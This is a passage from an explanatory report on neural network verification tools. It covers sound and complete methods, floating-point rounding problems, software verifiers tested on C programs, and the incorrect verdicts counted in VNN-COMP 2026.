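Some improvements preserve both soundness and completeness. Branch and bound can process many cases at once on graphics processors and use tighter bounds to discard cases earlier. Given enough time, it will still prove or disprove the property for a ReLU network. α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove impossible values, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. Training a network to be easier to verify also keeps the verifier complete, but it can make the network less accurate.

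Other methods remain sound but may return "unknown". They include bound propagation without splitting, approximate star sets, and merged variables for weight errors in convolutional layers. SuperSimple's reported total in the main track was 544 proofs using bound propagation alone, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

Methods that examine only part of a region give up soundness as well. These include FANNet+'s regional search, SobolBox and NNV's sampling mode. According to Tumlin and colleagues, the amount of computation the sampling mode needs depends mainly on how long the network takes to run.

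### Proofs over real numbers and programs that round

As the SoftSign example showed, a proof over real numbers may not hold for a program that rounds. Even the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that implement the same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs.

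The 2025 competition ran into this problem when the same counterexample violated a specification on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, first accepting only counterexamples that violated the specification on their own machine, then also accepting those that missed by up to one millionth. The second rule turned 19 of NNV's 747 "holds" verdicts into errors, along with 18 of CORA's 926 and 12 of NeuralSAT's 1,382, but none of α,β-CROWN's 1,493. The affected proofs may well be correct over real numbers, but the networks meet those specifications by such a small margin that rounding could cause a violation.

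A verifier also makes rounding errors of its own. On ordinary processors, PyRAT chooses bounds that allow for these errors. This makes its reasoning sound, but a proof about the deployed program must also follow that program's order of operations and its implementations of functions such as the exponential.

Software verifiers can account for those details because they analyse the program's source code. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They established the correct verdict for each program in advance, either by building the program to have that verdict or by trying every possible input.

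On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs, an incorrect one for 3%, and none for the rest. By these averages, about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. They also lacked full support for C's standard mathematical functions, but supplying explicit code for these functions hardly improved the results.

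Manino and colleagues used the settings that the tools' developers had chosen for a 2024 competition, so newer versions may do better. Most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of this benchmark. The researchers still conclude that existing software verifiers are not ready for this task.

### Wrong verdicts

In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect.

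| Tool | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Some of the faults counted in these numbers are much more serious than others. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. Such an error is much easier to detect than a false proof. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on the sentence benchmark. Two other tools solved that benchmark completely, and comparing the totals shows that at least 58 of the 86 penalties were for specifications that do not hold. It is impossible to tell from the totals whether NeuralSAT declared that these specifications hold or reported the violations without valid counterexamples.

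The true number of false proofs could be higher, because the organisers usually discover one only if another tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench addresses this by deliberately hiding counterexamples in its networks that ordinary attacks tend to miss. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect answer and NeuralSAT's other eight came from this benchmark. SoundnessBench has just 60 instances, so it tests only a small part of what the tools can do.

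Five tools, including PyRAT, NNV and Vibecheck, had no incorrect answers. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it came second overall. Its record is good evidence that it is reliable on these benchmarks, but the same limits on detecting false proofs apply to it.

A verifier can also produce a proof certificate for an UNSAT verdict, which a separate program checks. A bug in the verifier then matters less, because the checker should reject a faulty proof. These certificates can be very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents a method that removes facts the solver derived but did not need for its conclusion. The best version shortened proofs by 37% to 82% and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to verification time. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, but Ladner and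 colleagues name them as a long-term goal.
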